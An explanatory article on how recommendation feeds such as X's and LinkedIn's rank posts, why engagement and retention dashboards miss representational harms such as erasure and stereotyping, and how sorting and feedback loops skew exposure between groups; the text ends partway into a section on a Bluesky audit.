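# Why dashboards and retention metrics miss representational harms in recommendation systems

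## How a recommendation system is run and monitored

A recommendation system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order, from a collection too large to look through. The items may be posts, videos, songs, products, job adverts or other people's profiles. Companies judge how well these systems are working by a dashboard of regularly updated numbers, such as clicks, viewing time and the share of people who come back. Those numbers can hold steady or rise while the system shows members of some social group less than others, or shows them mostly in demeaning roles. Researchers call this representational harm, which means harm caused by how a group is depicted or by leaving it out.

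### One request through a feed

When somebody opens a feed, the app requests a sorted list of posts from the company's servers, which must return it within a fraction of a second. An elaborate model could not examine every post on a large site in that time, so the system works in stages, starting with quick, rough ones. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large system to follow because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces one post through the version that X released in 2025. The post is a reply by a user with a paid "verified" badge, on its way to a viewer who does not follow that user.

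The reply must first get into a pool of about 1,700 candidates. Some of these come from accounts the viewer follows. About 35 other sources add posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, chosen by models of the viewer's interests. Fixed rules drop the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or the viewer has already seen it. Other services then attach information, including the author's badge, a measure of similarity between post and viewer and, if X has switched that layer on, labels from the company's language model, Grok. After that, the main ranking model estimates fifteen probabilities, one for each action the viewer might take on the reply, such as liking, reposting or answering it.

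A list needs one number per item, and X gets it by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the score as

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is the weight of that action. The probabilities are forecasts, and later behaviour can prove them wrong. The weights are a different sort of thing, a judgement by the company about what each action is worth. In 2023 X gave a reply 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5; in August 2026 it published weights that cut the reply to 5. Some weights are negative. Social Media Today, a trade site relaying Business Insider's reading of the code, puts the 2026 weight for a viewer reporting the post at −234.

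A hypothetical example shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of weights. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, and gives post B 4%, 3% and 0.03%. With the 2026 weights, A scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023 = 0.077 and B scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.070 = 0.100, so B ranks higher. If the reply weight is lowered to 1, A ranks higher, by 0.037 to −0.020, even though the predictions are the same. Companies change these weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted in 2023 that Twitter had already updated its file of weights once since releasing the code.

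After summing a post's score, the system makes further adjustments before setting the final order. In the 2025 code, a post from a stranger keeps 0.75 of its score, and a reply keeps 0.75 of what remains, which leaves the reply in the example with 0.5625 of its original score. Filters can then remove posts that Grok has labelled as spam, gore, violence or adult content. Diversity rules reduce repetition. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned and AI-assisted reading of X's newer code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. The same reading reports that the system selects 50 posts to show 35, because late visibility checks will remove some. The system adds advertisements and suggested accounts last.

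LinkedIn's feed has the same structure. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes the gathering stage for posts from outside a member's network. A language model turns each member and each post into a list of numbers, and the system takes a few milliseconds to fetch the 2,000 posts whose numbers are closest to the member's. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the ranking stage that typically scores 512 candidates per request. It predicts actions such as a "long dwell", when the member stays on a post beyond a set time, and a "contribution", which is a like, comment or share. The system combines the predictions using weights, sorts the posts, and applies business rules to adjust the result.

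Published code shows only part of how a recommendation system runs. X's 2025 code release sets all thirty ranking weights to 0.0, to be overridden by values X keeps elsewhere, and omits the ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer point out that an auditor can often establish what the code does but not how large its effect is in production.

### Who is affected

The viewer is the person looking at the screen. The creator is the person or organisation whose item the system ranks, whether or not money is involved. Many items are also about somebody, such as the residents of the neighbourhood in a crime report or the women in a video about women drivers. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) calls these people, who may never have opened the app, the "subjects" of an item.

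One person can be a viewer, a creator and someone depicted or discussed in an item, but the system has very different amounts of information about each role. It records viewers' behaviour second by second. It records creators as account names attached to items. It may have no record of the people depicted or discussed beyond what the item contains. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) make finer divisions in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, adding, among others, songwriters who earn royalties when a service recommends somebody else's recording, and children whose teachers choose books from a recommended list. They also observe that research on recommendation has evaluated the viewer's experience almost exclusively.

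### Impressions and exposure

An impression is one item shown once to one viewer. Impressions are easy to count, but the count treats the top and bottom of a list as equal, even though many viewers stop before the bottom. Exposure, the attention an item or creator can expect, corrects for this by weighting each impression by its position in the list.

The usual weight for an item at a given rank is 1/log₂(1 + rank). Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, took this curve over from a standard measure of search quality. Its values for the first six positions are:

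| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

A post that 1,000 viewers each see once in first place has an exposure of 1,000. If the same viewers see it in sixth place instead, its exposure is about 356, but its impression count is still 1,000. A creator's exposure is the total exposure of all their items.

The logarithmic discount curve is a convention. Base 2 gives the first position a weight of exactly 1, and any other base would leave the ratios between positions unchanged. The steepness of the curve matters more than the base. Singh and Joachims describe position bias as the fraction of users who examine the item at a given position. A company that logs scrolling can estimate that fraction for its own product, but an outside auditor usually has to use an existing formula.

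### What the dashboard contains

Dashboards differ between companies, but a typical one has most of the following.

| Number | What it tells a manager | Calculated over |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | How often does a request fail? | Requests |
| Delay | How long does the list take to arrive? | Requests |
| Click rate | How often does an impression lead to a click? | Impressions |
| Session time | How long do people stay once they have opened the product? | Visits, or viewers |
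| Daily users | How many different people came today? | Viewers (a count, not an average) |
| 7-day retention | Of the people active on a given day, what share is active again a week later? | Viewers active on the first day |
| 30-day retention | The same, a month later | Viewers active on the first day |
| Offline accuracy | How well does the model predict actions already on record? | Logged impressions, requests or viewers |

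The right-hand column deserves more attention than it usually gets. A click rate calculated over impressions gives a viewer who saw 500 items fifty times the influence of one who saw ten. The two LinkedIn teams measure nearly the same thing in different units. Hertel and colleagues track time spent and the total number of likes, comments and reshares, so a member who comments forty times counts forty times. Ramanujam and colleagues aim to increase the number of different members who take at least one such action in a day, so each member counts at most once a day. Engineers commonly report delay as a percentile, such as the time within which 99% of requests finish, because an average would hide the slow requests.

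If 1,000 people use an app on 1 March and 400 of them use it on 8 March, its 7-day retention is 40%. Some companies instead count anyone who returns on any day during that week, which gives a higher figure, so two firms' numbers are seldom comparable. A company can also optimize its recommendations for retention as well as measure it. At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *Retentive Relevance*) asked viewers straight after a video how likely they were to return for more posts like it, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers predicted whether people came back the next day better than clicks and likes did. The team then trained a model to estimate these answers and used it to adjust the ranking.

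Offline accuracy is the most technical entry. Engineers take past requests, let a new model rank the items, and compare its output with what viewers went on to do. A common measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen impression that led to the action above a randomly chosen one that did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In general form, as Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, set it out, evaluators compute a quality measure M for each request q and take the mean:

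quality of system S = (1/|Q|) × Σ M(S_q, R_q), summed over all requests q in the test set Q

S_q is the list the system returns, and R_q is the record of what the viewer found relevant. The formula has no term for who made the items or who appears in them.

LinkedIn judges the accuracy of its gathering stage by how well it agrees with the company's own final ranking model. Ramanujam and colleagues measure the share of the ranking model's top posts that also appear among the gathering stage's best matches, then average that share over members.

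### Tests, launches and holdouts

If a new model does well in offline tests, the company tries it on live users in an A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to two groups, gives one group the new model, and compares the groups' averages after a week or two. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance is very probably caused by the new model.

Large platforms can detect very small effects this way. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes two successive launches on TikTok of a new candidate source for one category of content. The first raised engagement with that category by 2.38% and had no significant effect on overall engagement. The second added 1.77% in the category and 0.0111% overall, and even the overall increase was statistically significant. LinkedIn's new ranker had a much larger effect, raising time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments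 and reshares by 3.52%. Hertel and colleagues break these gains down by viewer, according to how active each member was. Time spent rose by 2.38% among daily visitors and by 0.82% among monthly ones, with no significant change among new members.

Companies decide whether to launch a model using rules agreed beforehand. Usually one or two metrics must improve, while others, known as guardrail metrics, must not get worse by more than a set amount. Common guardrail metrics include delay, crashes, user reports and unsubscriptions. If a model increases viewing time but makes the app noticeably slower, the team must fix the delay before launching. A problem that neither group of metrics measures cannot stop a launch.

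Short tests can't measure slow effects. Meta tested its survey-based ranking for 14 days, which was long enough to measure next-day returns but too short to measure 30-day retention. So companies also keep holdouts, randomly chosen groups of users who stay on an older or simpler version for months while everyone else receives each launch. Comparing the holdout with other users gives the combined effect of all the launches, which may be much smaller than the sum of the gains each team reported.

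### Faults and side effects

Most of this machinery exists to catch faults, which are departures from what the engineers intended, such as a server that stops responding, a stale model that stays in use, or a model input that arrives empty. Engineers find faults by comparing what happened with what should have happened. They compare an error rate with last week's level, and an automatic alarm goes off when the rate crosses a threshold. Subtler faults need a closer check. At LinkedIn, Hertel and colleagues scored logged sessions again offline and compared the results with the live system's scores, which should have been the same. Where the scores differed, the team found numerous bugs, many of them in how the live system prepared the model's inputs. A fault that affects few enough people can still go unnoticed, since a failure in one request out of a thousand barely changes the total.

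A side effect is an unintended consequence of a system doing what its engineers trained it to do. Li and Gao studied an example involving misinformation by rebuilding X's 2023 algorithm and calibrating a simulation of it on posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for posts linking to credible ones. The algorithm scores posts by a weighted sum of predicted engagement, so a high predicted chance of likes and reposts can make up for a low predicted chance of replies. As a result, posts linking to low-credibility sources gained more exposure than they would have if the algorithm had required some predicted replies or quotes. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure, and sometimes widened it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies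 and quotes narrowed the gap without reducing engagement.

This is a simulation of one platform's older code, so it cannot establish how large the effect is on X today, but it does show the pattern clearly. No part of the simulated system was broken, and a check like LinkedIn's would have found every score exactly as computed. An alarm for this kind of side effect must compare the exposure that a set of posts or people received with a stated level that they should have received, which the standard dashboard does not include.

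## What representational harm means when the output is a ranking

A company has to decide which harm it wants to prevent before it can choose how low exposure must fall to trigger an alarm. Most discussions of this question start from the distinction between allocative and representational harm in *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a good or an opportunity, such as a job or a loan, from members of a social group. A representational harm lies in how a group is depicted or in its absence.

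*Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) distinguishes representational from allocative harm with the case of a loan applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but who gets the loan anyway. The bank has withheld nothing, but if the label is wrong and the applicant comes to think less of themselves because of it, they have suffered a representational harm.

Researchers have studied allocative harms more, partly because refused loans are easier to count than changed attitudes. *The Problem With Bias* treated the two kinds of harm as related, and later writers do too. According to *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024), allocative harms are transactions, while representational harms affect beliefs over a long time and are often the root cause of allocative ones. For example, a recruiter whose feeds have shown engineers as men for years may pass over a woman's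 application, in which case a representational harm has contributed to her losing a job.

A ranking fits the distinction badly, because the same list depicts people and hands out attention.

### Types of representational harm

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, listed the forms that such harm takes in image tagging, where software attaches descriptive words to pictures. An earlier version of their list had five types, which Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, used to test automatic captions. The published version has four. It treats denying people the ability to self-identify as a harm to individuals, which can in turn cause any of the other four. All five carry over to a feed:

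| Type | What happens | Example in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | The system assigns people to a social group without asking them | A video app guesses gender from faces and puts a non-binary comedian in a row called "Funny women" |
| Reifying a group | The system treats a social category as natural and fixed | The app sorts all its presenters into "men" and "women" by appearance, as if there were only two genders and a face showed which |
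| Stereotyping | The output repeats an over-generalized belief about a group | Men's posts rank high when they are about work, and women's when they are about looks |
| Erasing | The output leaves out a group, or things bound up with its identity | A feed of wedding ideas offers two brides nothing but weddings of men to women |
| Demeaning | The output casts a group as less worthy of respect | The app places adverts for arrest records beside posts by people with typically Black first names |

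The wedding and arrest-record examples have real counterparts in search. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) quote somebody who searched for lesbian weddings and kept getting straight ones. They also cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that adverts were more likely to contain the word "arrest" when people searched for Black-identifying first names than for white-identifying ones.

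The stereotyping example could be harmful even if every post were truthful and every label correct. Katzman and colleagues make the same point about taggers that describe men by profession and women by appearance, since accurate tags can still portray the two sexes differently. Representational harm in a recommendation system normally takes this form, because the system mostly selects and orders what other people have made. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of fairness in search and recommendation, treats an unrepresentative list as a separate problem from the misrepresentation of a single item.

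Reducing one type of harm can increase another. Deleting the labels that mark groups is the most obvious way to stop reifying them, but it conflicts with the most obvious way to stop erasing them, which is to make sure those labels exist and work. An app that removes its "Deaf creators" topic no longer sorts people into Deaf and hearing, but it also makes Deaf creators harder to find. Katzman and colleagues add that requiring every group to be depicted the same way can also be a kind of erasure, because it denies that belonging to a group affects how people live.

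### Three accounts of what makes it a harm

Listing the types of representational harm does not explain why they are harmful. Suppose a feed shows women driving mainly in car crash compilations. There are at least three accounts of why this would be harmful, and they require different evidence.

Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms reproduce harmful social hierarchies by casting some groups as inferior and confining them to subordinate positions. These harms damage the standing of the whole group, so a feed that demeans women affects all women, including those who have never opened the app. Shelby and colleagues, who reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on algorithmic harm, adopted this account and extended it from image tagging to algorithmic systems in general. On this account, the harm depends on which group is insulted as well as on the insult. A feed full of BMW drivers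 crashing may be just as unkind, but it is unlikely to make BMW drivers a subordinate class.

Chien and Danks object that definitions of this sort leave causation implicit. The feed may reflect an existing inequality without making it worse. They also deny that a negative association is always wrong. A model that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy correctly, and deleting the association could lead lenders to approve people for loans without the support they need.

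The second account comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts distinguishes the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs with them, and the effects. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question, serves as a request, and may result in somebody passing the salt. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, apply this to text that language models generate. For them stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, and the harm is an effect of those acts, namely the further entrenchment of a harmful hierarchy. They define each act by the comparison it makes:

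- A stereotyping act treats the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and treats the shared trait as the mark of a genuine member.
- A demeaning act sets a group apart to its disadvantage, without making any trait a test of membership.
- An erasing act flattens differences that matter, as when somebody denies that bisexuality exists.

Reifying and denying self-identification drop off their list of acts, because Corvi and colleagues regard both as consequences of acts.

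Under this framework, a caption reading "typical woman driver" is easy to classify. A crash clip with no caption is harder, and an algorithm's selection of forty such clips is harder still. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they look for particular behaviours in language rather than at distributions, and that their framework would need adapting to go further. That is a serious limitation for feeds, where people often object only to the distribution. The framework is more useful for separating what a system does, which the company's logs record, from the effects. An older list of representational harms included the loss of people's ability to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues class this loss as an effect, which researchers cannot measure from outputs alone and would have to study in people over time.

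For Chien and Danks, the harm is a change in how people think or feel about a group, including their own, that could leave somebody worse off. A learner driver might lose confidence after watching the crash clips, or her instructor might start to expect less of her. Nearly all the existing definitions they reviewed pointed to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or violence, which Chien and Danks regard as a symptom of the harm. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these mental changes, such as the Social Phobia Inventory. But surveying users after every session would annoy them and bias the answers, so Chien and Danks expect that companies will often have to infer the changes from behaviour.

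Corvi and colleagues describe this work as complementary to theirs, since it catalogues effects and theirs catalogues acts. But the two accounts conflict. Suppose every viewer laughs at the crash clips and forgets them, and nobody's beliefs or feelings change. On Chien and Danks's definition, the feed has done no representational harm. Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment happens when a system produces its output, so the feed could still have done harm.

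Of the three, the hierarchy account is the easiest to apply to a ranking, because an auditor can compare exposure data with what historians and sociologists know about a group's treatment. But it assumes the causal step that Chien and Danks want demonstrated. An audit of outputs can show that a feed repeats a demeaning pattern, but not how many people think differently as a result.

### Is low exposure a representational harm?

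The accounts above mostly concern how a group appears. A simple shortage of exposure is harder to classify, because exposure is also something creators compete for.

Shelby and colleagues count both over-exposure and under-exposure of a group as representational harms, and treat erasure as the extreme of under-representation. The best argument for their view is that low exposure can hurt people who had nothing material to gain from being on the list. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* gives the example of image searches for "CEO", which in many systems over-represent white men. The women missing from the results have lost nothing material, at least directly, because employers don't hire from stock photographs, but viewers get a false impression of who runs companies. Shelby and colleagues quote a participant in an image search study who said a lack of representation "further promotes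 the idea that you don't belong".

Singh and Joachims, who use position weights to define exposure, belong to a line of research that treats attention as a resource to be shared out. Only one post can be first in a list, so a post in that position keeps every other post out of it. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* therefore links the problem to the economics of fair division, which has also dealt with allocating places on school courses and assigning papers to reviewers. This approach is valuable because it identifies who lost attention, how much they lost and who got it instead, without needing a theory of social hierarchies or minds. A musician or job candidate who loses attention soon loses money too. Shelby and colleagues classify it as allocative harm when creators are demonetized or a ranking system passes over candidates.

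Even a single paper can apply the labels "representational" and "allocative" inconsistently. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (2022) uses the exclusion that some LGBTQIA+ creators experienced on TikTok as an example of representational harm, and the suppression that such creators reported there as an example of allocative harm.

Other papers treat unequal exposure as both an allocative and a representational harm. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) argues that systematic differences in exposure can withhold economic opportunities and amplify stereotypes. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that creators outside the mainstream lose streams and revenue, and that their voices go unheard.

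Suppressing a group's creators is best understood as causing two harms, lost income for the creators and the group's absence from people's feeds, because each can occur without the other. If a platform paid suppressed creators all the income they had lost, they would be no poorer, but their group would still be missing from people's feeds. If the platform instead stopped recommending one Deaf comedian and gave all the exposure to another, the first comedian would lose a living, but viewers would see Deaf people just as often as before.

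The two harms also need to be measured differently. If an image search for "CEO" shows half its viewers only men and the other half only women, the sexes get equal exposure overall, and no photographer is treated unfairly. But each viewer sees CEOs of only one sex. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* makes the general point that alternating between different lists may be fair to the providers of items, while fairness to the people depicted may require each list to be mixed.

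The same statistics are often used to measure both representational and allocative harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, linked 104 measures to representational harm and 198 to allocative harm, and found that differences in outcomes between groups were a common warning sign of each. Katzman and colleagues also conclude that nobody can tell from a measure alone which harm its users had in mind. An auditor who reports that one group of creators received 20% less exposure than another still has to explain whether the problem is lost income, lost visibility or both, because paying the creators would make up only for the lost income.

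### What it takes to establish erasure

Erasure is the type of representational harm closest to low exposure, and the hardest to demonstrate, because the evidence is an absence. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines it in six parts. Erasure is the *de-emphasis* of a *target* in an *object of analysis* that ought to reflect certain *base knowledge*, compared with an *alternative* that does less to reproduce a set of undesirable *background conditions*. The paper defines erasure for language software but also mentions ranked lists, where a system can de-emphasize something by omitting it or ranking it lower.

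The table applies the six parts to a hypothetical feed of physics videos.

| Part | In the physics feed |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what loses emphasis | Women physicists |
| Object of analysis: where to look | All the lists that the app served to viewers interested in physics in one month |
| Background conditions: the patterns that the output should not repeat | The under-representation of women in science and discrimination against them |
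| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | All the physics videos available that month, of which women presented 30% |
| Alternative: a better output | A ranking of the same videos that gives women's videos 30% of the exposure |
| De-emphasis: how the actual output differs | Women's videos get 12% of the exposure, because they sit low in the lists or never reach them |

Base knowledge keeps the accusation reasonable, because a feed cannot show videos that nobody has made, just as a summary cannot include facts missing from the original article. But an analyst has to choose what the base includes. If it includes only the candidates that reach the final ranking model, the analyst will miss any earlier stage that discards women's videos. Liu and colleagues allow the base to be wider than the material a system can process. They argue that people may reasonably expect a general question-answering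 system to draw on knowledge written in other languages, even if its developers trained it only on English. By the same reasoning, the whole collection of physics videos is a fair base here.

Most disputes will be about which alternative to compare the feed with. The company might reply that women's videos attracted 12% of last month's likes and so deserve 12% of the exposure, which would mean there is no shortfall. Liu and colleagues' definition gives a reason to reject that standard. It requires an alternative to reproduce the background conditions less than the actual feed does, and the company's alternative is the actual feed. A campaigner might propose 50% instead, which would raise the shortfall from 18 percentage points to 38. Both sides have measured correctly, but they compare the feed with different alternatives. Until someone states which alternative they mean, there is no fact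 about whether the app has erased women physicists.

Liu and colleagues examined nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that authors rarely specified the alternative to erasure. One 2023 paper measured "geographic erasure" by having language models complete sentences such as "I am from" and comparing the probability of each country's name with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the two should match, and why the standard should be population rather than, for instance, where the model's users come from. An auditor who compares a feed with census figures needs to answer the same questions.

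They also argue that a single output can show erasure, which is commonly assumed to appear only as a pattern across many outputs. When they asked Claude and ChatGPT to list three female researchers in deep learning, both included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. One list of ten male physics presenters is weak evidence of erasure, since chance could easily produce it, but the same list would be sufficient evidence if the user had searched for women physicists.

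### Hard cases

Suppose that Deaf people make 1% of the posts on an app and receive 1% of the exposure. On average, their posts get as much exposure as anyone else's, so it is difficult to see an allocative harm. But if each session consists of 35 posts drawn at random in these proportions, about 70% of sessions (0.99³⁵) would contain no posts by Deaf people.

Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, would regard proportional exposure for a small group, such as Deaf creators, as a possible case of erasure. They want designers to keep a group's size from inappropriately influencing its prominence, so that diversity persists "independent of statistical presence". Their example is women surgeons, who may be fewer than male surgeons in the United States but do exist. But an app can't show posts that nobody has written, and if it put a Deaf creator into every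 session, a handful of people would have to represent all other Deaf people. Proportional exposure does not seem to be erasure in itself. The case for calling it erasure is much stronger when somebody can describe a better feed, for example if hearing people's posts about deafness consistently rank above Deaf people's own, or if Deaf creators post little because the app used to bury their work.

Exposure figures mislead in the other direction when a feed shows a group constantly, but only in clips that mock it. An auditor who counted impressions would find the group amplified. On the hierarchy account the feed is demeaning, and on the speech-act account many of the individual clips are too. Chien and Danks's account would still require evidence of how the clips affect viewers, though stress and shame are plausible effects. The feed may also erase the group, because, as Liu and colleagues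 point out, a stereotype hides the variety within a group. Viewers of these clips would never see its members as doctors or parents. The exposure also doesn't benefit the people in the clips if the accounts that post them belong to somebody else. To detect any of this, an auditor has to examine what the items depict as well as how often they appear.

A feed can also show a group fairly and fully, but only to its own members. Suppose an app has two groups of equal size, each containing viewers and creators, and never recommends one group's creators to the other group's viewers. All creators get the same exposure, and each group gets half the total. Wu and colleagues designed a group-to-group measure to detect this. For each pairing of an item group with a viewer group, it compares exposure with a target. Their example is a job site that matches Black employees with Black-owned businesses and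 white employees with white employers, which they call algorithmic segregation. Shelby and colleagues list such segregation as a loss of opportunity, and therefore as an allocative harm.

On an entertainment app the loss of opportunity is less clear, unless one audience is larger or spends more. The representational complaint concerns outsiders, who never see the group in their feeds. To apply Liu and colleagues' definition, an auditor would have to analyze those outsiders' feeds, because the totals look perfect. But separation is sometimes welcome. Katzman and colleagues note that visibility can expose people to violence, surveillance and the loss of a job, and a gay teenager may be glad that his posts reach only other gay teenagers. Whether the separation is harmful depends largely on whether the creators chose a narrow audience, which exposure data do not show.

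Filters on slurs create a different problem, since they also hide posts by members of the insulted group who have reclaimed the word. The speech-act account is most helpful here, because the abusive post and the reclaiming post use the same word to perform different acts, and a filter that matches words blocks both. Similar mistakes are well documented. Shelby and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers are more likely to rate mentions of LGBTQ identities as toxic, and Liu and colleagues cite research showing that blocklists can prevent speech about race. Katzman and colleagues report that when Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities.

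A slur filter can therefore reduce demeaning content in a feed while increasing erasure, and creators whose posts disappear may also lose income. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the setting should help decide which error is worse. Developers of a social media platform might remove certain tags to avoid demeaning people, while developers of image descriptions for blind users might accept some wrong tags to avoid leaving groups out. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a company can't excuse the harm by saying that its classifier is unable to distinguish reclaimed slurs from abuse, because the alternative output can be one that the present system cannot produce.

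## How correctly working code produces unequal visibility

Women's physics videos could end up with 12% of a feed's exposure even if nobody wrote a rule about women and all the code works as intended. Four ordinary features of a recommendation system can produce such a gap: it sorts items by score, learns from its own past choices, uses information that correlates with group membership, and learns from viewers who may favour some groups over others. All four usually operate together in a live feed, and an outsider can hardly separate their effects, so much of the evidence comes from worked examples, simulations and experiments.

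### Sorting

Singh and Joachims illustrate the effect of sorting with a website that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. An applicant's relevance is the share of these employers who would find that person suitable. The site sorts applicants from most to least relevant, and each applicant's exposure is the usual weight for their position.

| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
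|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| | Mean for men | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| | Mean for women | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The women's mean relevance is 4% lower than the men's, but their mean exposure is 45% lower. (Singh and Joachims write "30% less", which is close to the difference of 0.32 between the two mean exposures.) Sorting preserves only the order of the scores, so the women would get the same exposure whether they trailed the men by a thousandth of a point or by half a point.

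The site follows a rule from the 1970s called the Probability Ranking Principle, which puts items in decreasing order of their probability of relevance. For any position weights that fall with rank, this order gives searchers the greatest expected benefit, so an engineer who cares only about employers has no reason to depart from it. In this example, though, employers would lose little if the site did. Suppose it showed half the employers this list and the other half a list with the three women first. Men and women would then get equal exposure, and the total value to employers, measured as relevance multiplied by position weight, would fall by about 0.6%.

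Sorting produces unequal visibility between groups only when scores are close together and the small differences consistently favour the same group. If the applicants' relevance ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 within each sex, a difference of 0.03 between the men's and women's averages would barely affect the order. But items competing for the top of a feed tend to have similar scores, because earlier stages have removed the weak candidates. The cut-offs in those stages also reduce exposure more than any position weight does, since a post that narrowly misses a pool of 2,000 candidates gets none.

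How much attention an item loses by ranking low depends on how people read the list. For *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues took screenshots of Reddit's r/popular feed and rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions. They asked 585 people to pick one to three posts they would like to read more about. Moving a post from first place to sixth to tenth place lowered the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40%. Position had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was, and only 27 participants said position had influenced them.

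The logarithmic weights imply a steeper drop in attention, of 64% to 71%. Chan and colleagues' participants had a page of ten posts and up to two minutes to choose, so they probably read further down than someone scrolling casually. The 45% gap on the job site is therefore an illustration, and the true figure for a product depends on how its viewers behave.

### Feedback

The sorted list also skews the job site's data. Suppose 1,000 employers see the list, each position weight is the chance that an employer looks at the applicant in that position, and employers contact everyone they look at and find suitable. The men then receive an average of 563 contacts each and the women 298. Employers' opinions of the two groups differed by 4%, but the contacts recorded by the site differ by 47%. If the site scores applicants by their number of contacts, the women's lower exposure reduces their scores,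 which gives them low exposure again.

Engineers know about this problem and can correct for it. Dividing contacts by the number of employers who looked recovers the original figures of 79% for the men and 76% for the women. But the correction needs a good estimate of how many employers looked. It also can't help applicants the site has never shown, because zero contacts from zero looks provides no evidence about them.

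Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend what is already well known. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated how it develops. They trained several recommendation algorithms on ratings of films, music and products, and gave each simulated user a list of 30 items. Each user picked one item at random and rated it, the new ratings were added to the data, and the cycle repeated. On the product data, items recommended at random would have gained about one rating per cycle. The items that the algorithms recommended gained popularity much faster than that.

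Accuracy did not reliably predict which algorithms did this. The algorithm that was most accurate in the long run avoided the most popular items but almost never recommended the least popular ones. Two other accurate algorithms recommended less and less of the catalogue over time. Holzleitner and colleagues also tried two existing methods of reordering the lists to favour less popular items. At high strength, both had lasting effects on some of the data, but they did much less on product data with few ratings per item. A company that looks for feedback therefore has some chance of reducing it.

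Having many followers can start a feedback loop between exposure and engagement. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) examines feeds that gather candidate posts from the accounts a viewer follows. Creators with many followers appear in more of these candidate pools, so even before a model scores their posts, they have more chances of exposure. Ranking by popularity then turns early engagement into further exposure and leaves much of the available material unseen.

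This process disadvantages a social group only when that group starts behind, as often happens in music. In *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) simulated feedback loops using listening records and found that most of the algorithms they tested reduced the share of local artists in people's recommendations. Listeners in less represented countries, such as Finland, lost the most local music in the long term. Holzleitner and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation by Akpinar and colleagues of a network that recommends people to one another. Its recommendations increasingly favoured the male majority, and measures to make them fairer helped but did not remove the minority's long-term disadvantage.

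Feedback can also harm viewers in a minority group. In a simulation reported in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), women were the smaller group of users, and their profiles drifted further from their original tastes than men's did. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* warns that creators may also censor themselves to produce what the algorithm rewards, in which case the loop changes what people make as well as who sees it.

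### The Bluesky audit

Evidence from live feeds is harder to get because two posts that receive different exposure usually also differ in content. This problem can be avoided on Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a ranking algorithm for others to subscribe to. About 40,000 of these custom feeds exist. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 public feeds roughly every ten minutes between February and April 2026. They then searched for posts with identical text by different authors, published no more than two hours apart and competing for a place in the same list.

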